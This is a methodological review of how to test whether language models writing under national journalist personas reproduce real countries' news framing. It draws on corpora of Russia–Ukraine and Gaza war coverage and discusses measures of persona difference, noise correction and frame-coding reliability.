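*A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues, 2026) presents DNIPRO, a collection of 246,229 articles about the war between Russia and Ukraine, published from February 2022 to August 2024 by eleven outlets from Russia, Ukraine, the United States, Britain and China. A quarter of the articles were in Russian or Chinese, and the researchers machine-translated these into English before coding anything.

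Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, labelled each article with whichever of nine topical frames applied: economy, identity, morality, legal, policy, politics, public opinion, security and welfare. These labels capture less than frames in Entman's sense, since an article that blames Moscow for a missile strike and one that blames Kyiv would both count as "security".

Security was the most common topic in every outlet, and its share was highest in the Ukrainian ones. Politics came second, with higher shares in Russian and Chinese outlets. The economy featured most in Chinese media and the *Financial Times*, and Russian outlets gave more attention than others to legal matters. Explicit moral argument was extremely rare everywhere. The two sides' coverage looks fairly similar when judged by topic alone.

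The second most common frame, politics, was also the least reliably identified. Two experts who coded 200 articles agreed 74 per cent of the time on whether it was present, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. The Chinese interest in economics may partly reflect how the team collected the articles. They took Russian and American articles from sections devoted to the war, but found Chinese ones by searching for words such as "Russia", which would also bring in stories about trade. Still, *A Special Operation* (2022), an earlier comparison that used different statistical methods, also found that Chinese outlets concentrated on diplomatic and economic consequences. Western outlets concentrated on military and humanitarian matters, and Russian ones on justifications for the invasion, such as alleged bioweapons and neo-Nazis.

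The countries differ more in stance, meaning whether a sentence favours or opposes its target. Mohanty and colleagues compared stance towards Ukraine in two 15-day windows, at the start and end. Russian coverage went from mildly negative to overwhelmingly hostile, and Chinese coverage from mildly favourable to mildly unfavourable. American coverage became more supportive and British coverage more variable. Phi-4's labels matched those of each of two human coders on 70 to 73 per cent of a test sample, while the two humans' labels matched on 86 per cent.

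Two short windows can't show when or why attitudes changed. The second fell while Ukrainian troops were occupying part of Russia's Kursk region, which might explain much of the Russian hostility. The start of the first is also somewhat unclear, because the researchers describe that window in one place as the war's first 15 days and in another as the first 15 days of data collection, which began more than three weeks before the invasion.

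Sentiment, the positive or negative tone of the language, was a poor guide to framing. After the killing of civilians in Bucha in 2022, Russian outlets scored deeply negative towards Russia. The researchers attribute this to the software treating words for violence and destruction as negative, whoever is writing. A persona test that relied on such scores could wrongly classify Russian state media as hostile to Russia.

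The most important finding for persona tests is that outlets that contradicted one another rarely rebutted the rival account. Instead, they attributed the same acts to different people or wrote about something else. GPT-3.5 extracted individual claims about events including Bucha and the attack on a Mariupol hospital, and sorted them into six types, such as plain facts, attributed statements and explicit denials. TASS, the Russian state news agency, cited residents of Bucha and Mariupol who described torture by "Ukrainian nationalists". The Ukrainian site Censor.net cited eyewitnesses who described systematic killings in Bucha by the Russian army, and neither passage mentions the other version.

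A model that makes its Russian persona open with "Western media falsely claim" may therefore be writing a debate speech instead of imitating Russian news. It is unclear how often real outlets do this, because Mohanty and colleagues give examples but no rate, and present these analyses as demonstrations of what the corpus can do.

### Attackers and victims in coverage of Gaza

Differences in attribution also stand out in coverage of the Israel-Palestine war. Kaur and Arora (2025), in *Beyond the Battlefield*, collected about 22,000 English-language articles from October 2023 to February 2024, with roughly 9,500 from American outlets, 8,000 from British ones and 4,000 from Middle Eastern ones. They left out Israeli and Palestinian outlets to see how outsiders covered the war.

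American and British coverage used very similar general frames, though British outlets wrote somewhat more about quality of life and American outlets somewhat more about security. Middle Eastern outlets put more weight on health, regulation and security, and less on politics and public opinion. The frame labels came from a coding model, Mistral-7B, and are unreliable. When the researchers checked the model against articles that people had already coded, its average precision was 0.39, meaning that well over half of its labels for a typical frame didn't match the human coding.

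A more telling contrast came from software that identifies who does what to whom in a sentence. In descriptions of attacks, American and British outlets named Hamas as the attacker more often than Israel, while Middle Eastern outlets named Israel more often. Middle Eastern outlets often portrayed Palestinians as victims, while Western ones portrayed Israeli citizens, hostages and the Jewish community that way. Demonising language about Hamas was common in both American and British outlets, but British outlets, like Middle Eastern ones, also used a good deal of it about Israel.

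Casting one party as attacker and another as victim is close to what Entman describes as naming a cause and making a moral judgement. A persona test could copy this method by giving a model one set of facts and counting whom each persona puts in each role. But the study's "Middle East" category could not serve as a national reference, because it combines outlets from different countries, such as Hezbollah's al-Manar in Lebanon, Mehr News in Iran and Arab News in Saudi Arabia.

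### Whether frame categories carry across countries

Kaur and Arora took their general frames from the Media Frames Corpus, a set of American articles that researchers first coded for debates on immigration, tobacco and same-sex marriage. If these categories fit American news best, they could distort a comparison between countries. In *Generalizability of Media Frames*, Daffara, Dattawad and colleagues (2025) tested this by applying the corpus's 15 frames to 300 political and economic articles from G1, a Brazilian news portal.

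Two annotators, one Brazilian and one Portuguese, chose each article's main frame. Over four rounds, with discussion after each, they reached an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original American coders never exceeded 0.70. The higher agreement came partly from falling back on broad frames such as "economic" when nothing more specific fitted, so it doesn't clearly show that the categories worked. The annotators never used "cultural identity" and used six other frames fewer than 20 times each.

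Annotators who shared a language didn't always understand an article the same way. One headline about *bolsas* from two Brazilian agencies concerned student scholarships. The Brazilian annotator, who knew how much scholarships matter in Brazil, coded it as policy, while the Portuguese annotator took the word to mean the stock exchange and coded it as economic.

The frame categories transferred to Brazil better than automatic coding did. One classifier trained on the American articles scored 67 per cent on American news and 53 per cent on Brazilian news. GPT-4o, without that training, scored 46 per cent on American news and 59 per cent on Brazilian news. Daffara and colleagues conclude that the 15 frames are usable abroad if researchers rewrite the guidelines with local examples. In persona tests, such broad categories could make countries look more alike than they are, because a model could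 match the Brazilian mix of frames exactly without reproducing what was distinctive about the Brazilian articles.

### Framing through the choice of stories

A newspaper can also frame a foreign country by deciding when to write about it. In *Framing and Agenda-setting in Russian News*, Field, Kliger and colleagues (2018) studied more than 100,000 articles that the Russian newspaper *Izvestia* published between 2003 and 2016. A larger share of articles mentioned the United States in years when Russia's GDP was lower (correlation of −0.83).

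To see which change came first, they fitted monthly data to an equation:

change in US mentions = α × (last month's change in US mentions) + β × (last month's change in the Russian stock market)

The estimate for β was −0.35 and statistically significant. A 10 per cent fall in the market was followed a month later by a rise of about 3.5 per cent in mentions of the United States. Market changes from two months earlier did not reliably improve the prediction, and changes in news coverage did not predict the market. After the worst months, articles about the United States also used more words about terrorism and America's enemies. Some articles condemned American conduct in Iraq, others described threats to Americans, and others played down American military power.

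Field and colleagues interpret this as a strategy of distraction. The timing fits but doesn't prove intent, because a worldwide crisis could both hurt the Moscow market and produce more American news soon afterwards. In 2008, the one year that broke the annual pattern, Russian GDP peaked and *Izvestia* still wrote a lot about the United States, which had a financial crisis and a presidential election that year.

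*Behind the Enemy News* (Makeev and Bastos, 2025) compared the topic tags that Russian state media and the BBC attached to their articles during the war in Ukraine. The state outlets' Russian-language news often played down the mobilisation crisis, the rebellion by the Wagner mercenary group and the Ukrainian counteroffensive. Countries at peace also differ in which events they cover. *A Multilingual Similarity Dataset for News Article Frame* (2024) found that trade was the strongest predictor of whether two countries' media covered the same events. Sharing an official language or NATO membership also predicted more overlap.

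The usual persona experiment cannot detect differences in which events each country's press covers, because the researcher picks the event. A model told to write about Wagner's rebellion can't leave it out. A researcher could instead give the model 20 of the day's stories and ask it to choose five for the front page, as a Russian editor would.

### Which texts represent a country

DNIPRO's list of outlets shows how much depends on the choice of texts. The counts below add up to slightly more than the published total.

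| Label | Articles in DNIPRO | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| American | CNN, 5,760 | One cable news network |
| British | *Financial Times*, 4,218 | One business newspaper |
| Ukrainian | Censor.net, 31,748; *Kyiv Independent*, 19,706; *European Pravda*, 2,212; all in English | Three private outlets, in the form foreigners read |
| Russian | TASS, 60,002, and Sputnik, 53,139, in English; *Izvestia*, 50,485, in Russian | State and pro-government media, mostly in English |
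| Chinese | Xinhua, 11,152, in Chinese; *China Daily* and *Global Times*, 10,206 together, in English | State and Communist Party media, about half in English |

DNIPRO uses CNN alone to represent American framing. CNN's coverage became more supportive of Ukraine over a period in which Republicans in the House of Representatives held up military aid for months. If a model's American journalist doubted the value of that aid, a researcher using DNIPRO would conclude that the article didn't match American framing. Replacing CNN with Fox News or Breitbart, both of which Kaur and Arora included, could reverse that conclusion. The British label has a similar problem, since a British persona would have to write like a financial journalist to match it. American outlets also differed in earlier coverage of other countries. According to *To Love or to Loathe* (2015), the *Wall Street Journal* wrote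 more favourably about China than the *New York Times* did, and the gap had widened substantially over two decades.

"The Ukrainian framing" depends on how a researcher weights the outlets. Censor.net, which Mohanty and colleagues regard as influential at home, supplies 59 per cent of it if every article counts equally. If every outlet counts equally, two-thirds comes from the other two outlets, which they regard as shaping Ukraine's image abroad. The reference contains no Ukrainian-language text under either weighting. Ownership also complicates the comparison between countries, because DNIPRO's Russian articles come from state-aligned media and its Ukrainian articles from private media. *Triangulating Temporal Dynamics in Multilingual Swiss Online News* (2026) cites evidence that an outlet's type and ownership explain differences in coverage better than its language region does.

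A large state media archive would not solve the problem either, because state media are only a fraction of a country's media, as Li and colleagues note. State media are also a poor substitute for public opinion. Within 48 hours of the invasion, Russia banned its media from calling it a war, so the phrase "special military operation" in *Izvestia* reflects the law and not necessarily the writer's view. Makeev and Bastos warn that government interference and self-censorship also affect polls in authoritarian countries.

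Foreign-language editions are convenient for researchers who read only English, but they are written for outsiders and may differ from domestic coverage. The best evidence of this comes from two Russian state outlets with the same parent company and editor-in-chief. *Selling War at Home and Abroad* (Makeev, Alley and Bastos, 2026) compared RIA Novosti, which serves Russians, with the international edition of RT. RIA Novosti put more emphasis on the threat from Ukraine and the high stakes of the war, and less on its risks. RT wrote more about other countries' responsibility and the danger of nuclear escalation. On the day of the invasion, both outlets reported Putin's speech, but only RIA Novosti quoted the part about war over Crimea being inevitable.

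Editions for different foreign audiences also vary. Samantha Bradshaw and colleagues found that Russian state-backed coverage in 12 languages partly converged and partly diverged to suit Russia's aims in each region, according to American University (2024). *Tailoring Narratives on War in Ukraine* found the same mixture in Sputnik, one of DNIPRO's largest sources. Some narratives changed with the language, but every edition presented Russia as a victim and the West as a threat. English-language Sputnik may therefore be adequate for testing whether a model knows Moscow's basic story, but it is a weak reference for how a Russian journalist writes for Russians.

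Translation can remove framing even from domestic texts. Russian has two common ways to say "in Ukraine". *Na Ukraine* is the traditional form, which many Ukrainians hear as treating their country as a region, and *v Ukraine* uses the preposition normal for states. Both become "in Ukraine" in English, so even an accurate translation loses the political signal. *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (2025) found that machine translation considerably narrowed the range of words by choosing the most common equivalent, while human translators slightly widened it. Mohanty and colleagues chose their Chinese translation system after two native speakers had rated translations of ten Xinhua articles for accuracy and fluency, but those ratings may not show whether loaded terms survive.

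### What a usable reference needs

A few requirements apply to most tests, whichever kind of persona they use.

- **The same event and date.** Chinese stance towards Ukraine changed sign between DNIPRO's two windows, so a "Chinese" article with no date has no correct score. Even a huge corpus can be thin for one event. DNIPRO's sample for the Mariupol hospital attack has 138 articles, fewer than 13 per outlet on average.
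- **The same audience and kind of text.** A persona writing for Russians needs Russian-language domestic news for comparison, and an editorial needs other editorials.
- **Original wording.** Researchers can use translations to sort articles by topic, but someone who reads the language should check for loaded words. DNIPRO's creators could not republish the articles for copyright reasons, so anyone who wants the wording has to collect it again from the links.
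- **Human coding of at least a sample.** If one language model writes the persona texts and another labels the real ones, a mistake they share can look like a match.
- **Several outlets per country.** These should differ in politics and ownership and, where the state controls the press at home, include journalists in exile. *Infini-News* (2026), a collection of 1.3 billion news articles that researchers can filter by outlet, language and place, could supply many of them.

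Sampling several outlets per country lets a researcher measure variation within each country, which an average hides. In an invented example, coders rate how strongly articles blame Russia for the war, from 0 to 10, and one American outlet averages 8, another 4 and a Russian outlet 1. A model whose American persona always writes articles that score 6 would match the American average but resemble neither American outlet. To reproduce American coverage, it would have to write some articles like the first outlet's and some like the second's. The gap of 4 points between the American outlets is also larger than the gap of 3 between the second American outlet and the Russian one, so a score of 4 on a single article is weak evidence of which country it came from.

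## How to measure whether the text differs and not only the persona

Because articles vary so much within each country, a persona test has to compare many of them. Suppose a researcher asks a model for 50 articles on the raid on Caracas as a Russian journalist, 50 as an American journalist and 50 with no persona. The claim that the model "wrote like a Russian" could then mean any of four things:

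- The model accepted the persona, so it did not refuse and it kept to the role.
- A reader or a program can tell its Russian articles from its default output.
- Its Russian and American articles differ by more than generation noise.
- Its Russian articles resemble what Russian journalists publish.

A researcher has to measure separately whether a persona's text differs from the default output, whether it differs from another persona's text, and whether it resembles the country's newspapers, because one can be true while another is false. Two journalist personas might both write in the first person, which would separate them from the default output but not from each other. An American persona's text might closely resemble American newspapers and still be indistinguishable from the default output, if the default output already reads like an American newspaper.

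### Whether the model accepted the persona

Whether the model accepts the persona is the easiest thing to check and the least informative. A researcher counts the replies in which the model refuses the role, drops it partway through or obscures it with disclaimers.

Counting refusals matters mostly because they can distort the other measurements. If a model writes the American article but answers the Russian prompt by saying it cannot speak for a nationality, the two texts will share almost no words, and software will record a large difference between the countries. If the model refuses both requests in the same words, the software will record no difference, as it would for two identical articles. Researchers should report refusals separately and exclude them from the text comparison.

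### Whether the text differs from default output

The best-known method, *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), is designed to detect caricature in texts that GPT-4 wrote as members of various social groups. It splits caricature into individuation (the text can be told apart from default output) and exaggeration (the persona's defining traits crowd out the topic).

To measure individuation, researchers generated 100 texts under a persona and 100 from a prompt that said only "person" or something equally neutral. They turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then trained a classifier on 80 per cent of the texts to separate the two sets and tested it on the rest. An accuracy of 50 per cent would be no better than chance.

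GPT-4 passed this test too easily for the result to be very useful. When the prompts imitated an opinion interview, mean accuracy was above 95 per cent for all 15 personas. The interview answers varied little, so a small but regular difference, such as a stock opening phrase, would be enough to identify a persona's answers.

Exaggeration takes more work. For the raid on Caracas, the method would need two sets of texts besides the Russian persona's own. One has a topic but no persona ("a person posted the following comment on the raid"), and the other has a persona but no topic ("a Russian posted the following comment"). The words that statistically distinguish these two sets mark the ends of an axis, with the topic at one end and the persona at the other. The software measures how closely each text lines up with the axis and rescales the result:

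exaggeration = (persona and topic − topic only) / (persona only − topic only)

In an invented example, the Russian comments on the raid have a value of 0.05, the comments with no persona have −0.20, and the Russian comments with no topic have 0.30. The score is 0.25 / 0.50, or 0.5, so the Russian comments on the raid would lie halfway between an ordinary comment on the raid and a text only about being Russian.

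In simulated online forums, Cheng and colleagues found the highest scores for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving. This is mildly encouraging for tests of national framing because a contested event is a specific topic.

The method's weakness for this purpose is that GPT-4 wrote the texts at both ends of the axis. A high score means that a text resembles GPT-4's portrayal of a Russian, accurate or not. If real Russian commentary on Caracas focused on Russia's own past, a faithful imitation could score as a caricature. A low score doesn't prove that a text is accurate either, since the "woman" persona scored low even though its texts contained several gender stereotypes.

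### Whether personas differ by more than noise

CoMPosT compares each persona with a default. *GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol for monitoring how models explain the news to different people. A researcher can adapt it to compare personas with one another and to allow for chance.

They took recent stories from the BBC and Reuters, which were less likely to be in the models' training data, and reduced each to a headline and a short description. They combined every story with 42 identities and seven types of question, giving 42 × 7 = 294 prompts per story for each model. The questions included how the story affects the reader, how the reader should interpret it given their values, and which policies in it would affect the reader's life. The main study covered four batches of news and 23 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

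The protocol does not score single answers. It groups the 42 identities under race, religion, gender and sexuality, geography, economic position and politics, and compares the answers within each group. If z stands for the list of numbers that represents a text, scaled to length 1, the calculation has three steps:

D = the average of (1 − zᵢ · zⱼ) over all pairs of different identities

N = the average of (1 − zᵃ · zᵇ) over all pairs of repeated answers to the same identity, averaged again over identities

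S = max(0, D − N)

The product zᵢ · zⱼ is 1 when two texts have the same profile. For the word-based profiles used here, it is 0 when the texts share no words. D (pairwise dispersion) is the typical distance between answers to different identities, N (within-identity noise) is the distance that chance alone produces, and S is the corrected score.

Subtracting N is more than a rough adjustment. Let r be the average of all the texts the model would write as a Russian, and a the same average for an American. The expected distance between a Russian and an American text is 1 − r · a. The expected distance between two Russian texts is 1 − |r|², and between two American texts 1 − |a|². Taking the mean of the last two away from the first leaves

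D − N = ½ |r − a|²

which is half the squared distance between the two averages. It is zero only if the averages coincide. With a small sample, though, D − N can fall slightly below zero by luck, and the cut-off at zero then turns every unlucky negative into a zero while leaving the lucky positives alone. A researcher who averages many cut-off scores will find a small persona effect where none exists. It is safer to average D − N first.

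Haque and colleagues also ran controls, which are the most useful part of their results for anyone designing a persona test.

| Condition | Mean dispersion |
|---|---|
| Real identities | 0.050 |
| Real identities, question reworded | 0.048 |
| Meaningless labels such as "Group A" | 0.023 |
| No identity | 0.018 |
| Same prompt repeated | 0.014 |
| Real identities, stories about sport, weather and the like | 0.039 |
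| Real identities, stories about immigration, voting, conflict and the like | 0.058 |

Identities do change the text. Dispersion across identities was 0.050, and subtracting the noise of 0.014 leaves 0.036, although the noise was measured on a smaller set of cases. But even meaningless labels exceeded the noise by 0.009, a quarter of that remainder, and stories with no obvious bearing on identity produced two-thirds as much dispersion as stories with an obvious bearing on it.

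For example, in answers about the Texans' late comeback win over the Jaguars in American football, some models told Hispanic readers that football is popular in many Hispanic communities and told rural readers about grit and determination. One answer to a Hispanic reader mentioned stereotypes about conservatives, apparently because the model had mixed up its prompts. These additions all raise the score, including the mistaken one.

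Questions about policies and actions changed the text most (0.072), and questions about values and emotions changed it least (0.040 each). Among the groups of identities, gender and sexuality had the largest effect (0.070) and political orientation the smallest (0.039). This is awkward for anyone using the protocol to study political framing, because political labels are the most likely to change what a reader thinks an event means. The wording of the questions may explain the result, since a jobs report has different practical consequences for a student and a pensioner but not for a liberal and a conservative.

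OpenAI's models had the lowest average (0.041), followed by Anthropic's (0.052) and Google's (0.056). Results varied considerably between batches of news. Gemini-2.5-flash averaged 0.073 with a standard deviation of 0.041 across the four batches, so testing it on one event could have led to a very different conclusion.

The protocol also measured tone, with software that rates how positive or negative a text is. Tone differed by 0.513 across identities and by 0.492 across repeats of the same prompt, so nearly all of the difference between identities was noise. Without the repeats, a researcher would have attributed that difference to the identities.

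### What has to change for national personas

The 42 identities are mostly American social groups, such as "Midwest working-class White", "Coastal Elite" and "Veteran", and none is a foreign nationality. The prompts also assign the identity to the reader, not the writer ("I am Y. Tell me how this news article X impacts me"), and a standing instruction describes the model as an expert on how news affects demographic groups. The protocol therefore measures how much a model tailors an explanation when more or less asked to. The formulas work equally well for a model writing as a Russian, but the published numbers do not apply to that case.

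A bigger problem is that the protocol's main score ignores word order and meaning. It uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by how often each word occurs in it and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. If every answer to a Muslim reader contains "Muslim" and every answer to a Hindu reader contains "Hindu", the measured distance between the two sets of answers grows even if the rest of the text is the same.

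Haque and colleagues repeated the scoring with a sentence encoder, which represents meaning better than word counts do, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.82. So the pattern does not depend entirely on counting words. But encoder scores also differ when one text is about Muslims and another is about Hindus, so agreement between the two methods does not show that framing has changed.

TF-IDF compares wording, so its scores can misrepresent differences in framing. The two invented passages on Caracas near the start shared a frame but little wording ("serious questions of international law", "a difficult legal debate"), so TF-IDF would score them as fairly different. It would score two reports as almost identical if they differed only in saying "arrested" or "abducted", even though that choice changes the framing. No human read the answers in the pilot, and Haque and colleagues present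 the scores as a way of finding cases for people to review.

Temperature, the setting that controls randomness, also matters. The study used 0.2, which keeps a model close to its most probable wording, so repeated answers vary little. At the higher settings common in chatbots, answers would vary more and the same persona effect would be harder to see.

Some researchers report a share of the variation instead of subtracting noise. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) calculates how much of the total variation among answers to 3,125 versions of a prompt belongs to each part of the prompt:

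share = (total variation − variation among prompts that agree on that part) / total variation

This measures the persona's effect on the same scale as the effect of the wording around it, so a researcher can see whether "Russian" matters more than rephrasing the question. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), a paper on personas that collapse into one another, uses a similar share for features of style and finds a mean of 0.505 for one model and 0.166 for another, whose variety was mostly noise. The share can mislead when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, because a trivial difference between personas can then account for most of the variation.

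### Contradiction between accounts

One way to get closer to meaning is to test whether two accounts conflict. A natural language inference model reads two statements and estimates the probability that the second contradicts the first. Because the order can affect the estimate, Lamia, Hossain and Khan (2025), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, scored each pair of persona texts in both directions and took the average:

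contradiction = ½ [P(B contradicts A) + P(A contradicts B)]

Software that checks for contradictions would catch a Russian persona calling the Chinese balloon a research airship while an American one calls it a spy craft. It is much less suited to detecting differences in emphasis. Articles about Maduro's drug charges and about Venezuelan sovereignty can both be true, so the software may well find no contradiction even though they define the problem differently. Since the real outlets that Mohanty and colleagues collected rarely rebutted one another, a high contradiction score could even count against a model.

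### Coding the frames

The most direct approach is to have coders read each text with the persona's name, city and nationality removed, and record its frame under Entman's four headings. Removing these details prevents phrases such as "As a Russian journalist" from influencing the coding.

How far to trust a language model to code frames depends on which human agreement score it is compared with. Kunjar and colleagues defined seven frames for American news about the 2022 mpox epidemic and had two people code 100 articles. The coders' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.57 when they worked alone and 0.84 after they discussed their differences. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.63 against the final human coding, and two open models reached about 0.5.

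More recent evidence is more favorable to the models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three doctoral students repeat coding tasks from 14 political science studies. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their agreement with each other averaged 0.61, and agreement between the students and every model but the oldest ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the seven harder tasks, the students' agreement with each other fell to 0.28, while those models' agreement with the students ranged from 0.29 to 0.44. People and models also had trouble with the same texts.

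These findings can be reconciled, because the three students had no training on the tasks and did not confer. That makes them comparable to Kunjar's coders in their first round, whom Claude also matched. A good model seems to code about as well as a careful person working only from the instructions. Two people who have argued over the hard cases do better, at least on the evidence from mpox.

Clear instructions help both human coders and models. For one task, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the coding rules with firmer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the student coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that level. Before attributing poor coding to a model, a researcher should check whether two people agree when they follow the same instructions.

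Frames about international affairs may be harder to identify than average. One of Kunjar's seven frames, "global relations", covered whether countries should cooperate against the disease or look after themselves first. The human coders scored 0.39 on it at first and 0.71 after discussion. Claude scored 0.51, and the open models about 0.25. Only a tenth of the articles contained this frame, so the figures are rough, but it is the frame closest to the subject of a national persona test.

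Models also tend to mark framing where people do not. In Sobhy's (2026) audit of French headlines, *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, three models voted on whether each headline used certain devices, and two outsiders then coded 499 headlines without seeing the votes. The models found 86 per cent of the headlines that the people marked as presenting something as a threat, but the people agreed with only 42 per cent of the models' threat labels. A researcher who relied on those votes could mistake the models' false positives for a Russian persona's tendency to present events as threats.

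Older models were sensitive to phrasing too. Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024), in *Decoding News Narratives*, asked GPT-4 whether headlines about gun violence were framed. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, dropped from 65 to 47 out of 100 when they reworded the question. When the prompt included a definition of framing, the same change lowered the score by 8 points. GPT-4 often mistook emotional language for framing. Current models may well be less sensitive, and rerunning the coding with reworded instructions is an easy way to check.

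Random coding mistakes across all the texts will make two personas look more alike than they are. But if the coder makes more false positives on Russian texts than on American ones, it will create a difference that isn't real. A researcher should have people check a sample from each persona and compare the error rates, because a single rate for the whole collection would hide any difference between them.

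### Distance to what the country writes

To show that text written under a Russian persona resembles Russian journalism, a researcher still needs to compare it with real Russian coverage of the same event, from an archive such as DNIPRO or the state media collection of Li and colleagues.

A simple check compares each persona's article with articles from the Russian and American press. The Russian persona's article should be closer to the Russian press, and the American persona's article should be closer to the American press. Only the difference between the two distances means much, because a chatbot's text will differ from any newspaper's. It has no named witnesses, no quotations from that morning's briefing and usually a tidier structure.

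Once the frames are coded, the researcher can compare the mix of frames in the persona's articles with the mix in the country's real ones. If a third of Russian articles blame Washington's appetite for oil, about a third of the Russian persona's should too. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two mixes lie from their midpoint, and is zero when they are the same. Sobhy used it to compare 25 French outlets with the French press as a whole, scoring wording and choice of stories separately. The two scores were correlated but left nearly half of the variation between outlets unexplained, so an outlet can be unusual in what it covers but ordinary in how it words it.

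Sobhy also points out that an outlet can use charged language often and still score low if it mixes its devices in the usual proportions. Likewise, if a persona blames, warns and insults in the right proportions but three times as often as it should, the divergence will not reflect the excess. Researchers should therefore report how common framing is as well as what kind it is.

### A worked example

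The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher collects Russian and American press articles on one event, has a model write about the same event under a Russian and an American persona, and measures the distances between all these sets of texts in the same way.

| | Between the two countries | Within one country or persona | Corrected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's texts | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
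| Real press | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

After the correction, the difference between the personas is a third of the difference between the real presses (0.06 / 0.18). Without it, the ratio would have been nearly half (0.14 / 0.30).

The researcher then deletes words that only announce a nationality, such as "Russian", "as an American" and "here in Moscow", and measures again. The distance between the personas falls to 0.10. Suppose the noise stays at 0.08 and deleting the same words from the press articles doesn't change their figures. The corrected difference is now 0.02, and the ratio drops from a third to a ninth. The deleted words therefore accounted for two-thirds of what seemed to be national framing.

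Deleting nationality words can also remove framing. "American aggression" becomes "aggression", and the reader can no longer tell who is being blamed. Replacing the words with a placeholder such as "Country A" preserves more of the meaning. It is best to report the ratio both with and without the words, since the true figure probably lies between the two.

The ratio is an illustration, not a published standard, so no agreed value counts as success. Because the corrected differences are squared distances, a ratio of one third means a gap about 58 per cent as wide as the real one, and a ratio of one ninth means a gap a third as wide. The ratio also measures only the size of the differences, so a Russian persona that filled its articles with stereotypes such as snow and chess could reach the same ratio as one that reproduced Moscow's view of Venezuela.

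Suchecki and Florès (2026) measured models against human variation, though in surveys and not in news. For *Answering the persona, not the person*, they built 14,000 personas, each from the details of one real respondent in a 28-country European survey, and put 15 of the survey's attitude questions to two models. They expressed all variation as a fraction of the variation among the real people's answers. On that scale, the variation explained by the persona's details was 0.62 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.47 in GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.19 in the people themselves, so a model can score above the human level.

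The part due to country was 0.060 for the real people, 0.087 for Gemini and 0.037 for GPT-5-mini. By this measure, Gemini overstated the effect of nationality by almost half, and GPT-5-mini understated it by more than a third. These personas also included age, income and 21 personal values, so personas with only a nationality might give different results.

Suchecki and Florès also found that when they gave a model the same persona repeatedly, its answers varied only 12 per cent as much as those of real people who fit the same persona. Running a prompt 50 times therefore does not reproduce the variation among 50 Russians. In the middle column of the worked example, which uses invented figures, the model's texts vary by 0.08 within a persona and the real press by 0.12 within a country, so the model would miss some of the disagreement inside each country as well as most of the disagreement between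 countries.

### What each pattern would imply

A model can reproduce some countries' framing better than others'. It might match the American press, because its default output is already close to American coverage, but exaggerate the Russian press's typical framing. Averaging the two results would give a respectable score that is accurate for neither country, so each pair of countries needs its own result.

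| Pattern | What the measurements show | What it would imply about homogenisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The corrected difference is near zero once nationality words are gone, and coders find the same frames under every persona. | Asking for a national voice would not restore variety. Heavy use of the model would make reporting more alike, whether the cause is missing knowledge or trained caution. |
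| Matched | The ratio is near 1, each persona is closest to its own country's press, and the mix of frames and the variation within each country are about right. | The model can produce the variety. Any uniformity would come from default output and from users who never ask for anything else. |
| Exaggerated | The ratio is well above 1, or a few stock themes dominate and texts under one persona barely vary. | Countries would stay distinct or drift further apart on the page, but disagreement within each country would disappear. |
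| Refused | The model declines or hedges under some or all personas. | If it refuses every persona, the rival framings drop out together. If it refuses only some, the countries it will speak for gain ground. |

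## Experiments in which the persona chooses or rates

Comparing hundreds of persona-written articles with a country's press coverage is slow, so many researchers give the persona a question with a fixed set of answers. The persona picks one of several accounts of an event, or rates a country, and the researcher tallies the answers without having to decide what counts as a frame. But because the persona writes almost nothing, these experiments can show which framing a model recognises or prefers, but not whether it could produce one.

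### The Chinese patriot

Salnikov and colleagues collected 109 events from 55 conflicts, mostly from the 18th to the early 21st century, to test national viewpoints. Each event comes with a neutral description and the rival viewpoints of two countries, drawn from the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. Their project page gives the First Opium War as an example. The British viewpoint is that Britain mainly wanted to expand free trade, which eventually benefited China too. The Chinese viewpoint is that the Qing dynasty had legitimate reasons to protect its people's health and its sovereignty.

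Each model read the description and chose one of four positions: the first country's view, the second country's view, both incorrect or misleading, or both equally correct. It gave the number of its choice and a reason. The researchers asked every question three times. The table shows the percentage of answers for each position when the models were prompted in English about events between the United States and China.

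| Model | American view | Chinese view | Both or neither | Chinese view when told to be a Chinese patriot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (OpenAI) | 81 | 19 | 0 | 95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 29 | 24 | 48 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | 31 | 21 | 48 | 93 |
| GigaChat-Max (Sber, Russia) | 71 | 14 | 14 | 100 |

Without a persona, every model chose the American view more often than the Chinese one, even the model made in China. When the researchers told the model that it was "a Chinese patriot" and had to answer "based on the Chinese perspective", the preference reversed completely.

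These percentages rest on only 14 of the 109 events, the disputes between the United States and China. GPT-4o-mini's 81 per cent is 34 answers out of 42, but the three answers about each event are not independent evidence. The appendix gives 78.6 and 92.9 per cent instead of 81 and 95, which would be 11 and 13 events out of 14 if each event counted once. If the 14 were a random sample of such disputes, 11 out of 14 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 52 to 92 per cent. The effect of the patriot prompt is much better supported, because the number of events for which the Chinese view was chosen rose from 3 to 13.

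The patriot prompt shows that models can recognise which viewpoint favours a country and follow an instruction to choose it. Salnikov and colleagues supplied both viewpoints, and the texts often name the country they favour. The Soviet viewpoint on the Greek Civil War, for example, mentions the Soviet Union twice. A model could therefore pick the text that took China's side without any information about how Chinese writers describe the event. Grok, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini also drafted some of the descriptions and viewpoints, which the researchers then reviewed and partly rewrote. In those cases, a model may be recognising another model's version of Chinese opinion.

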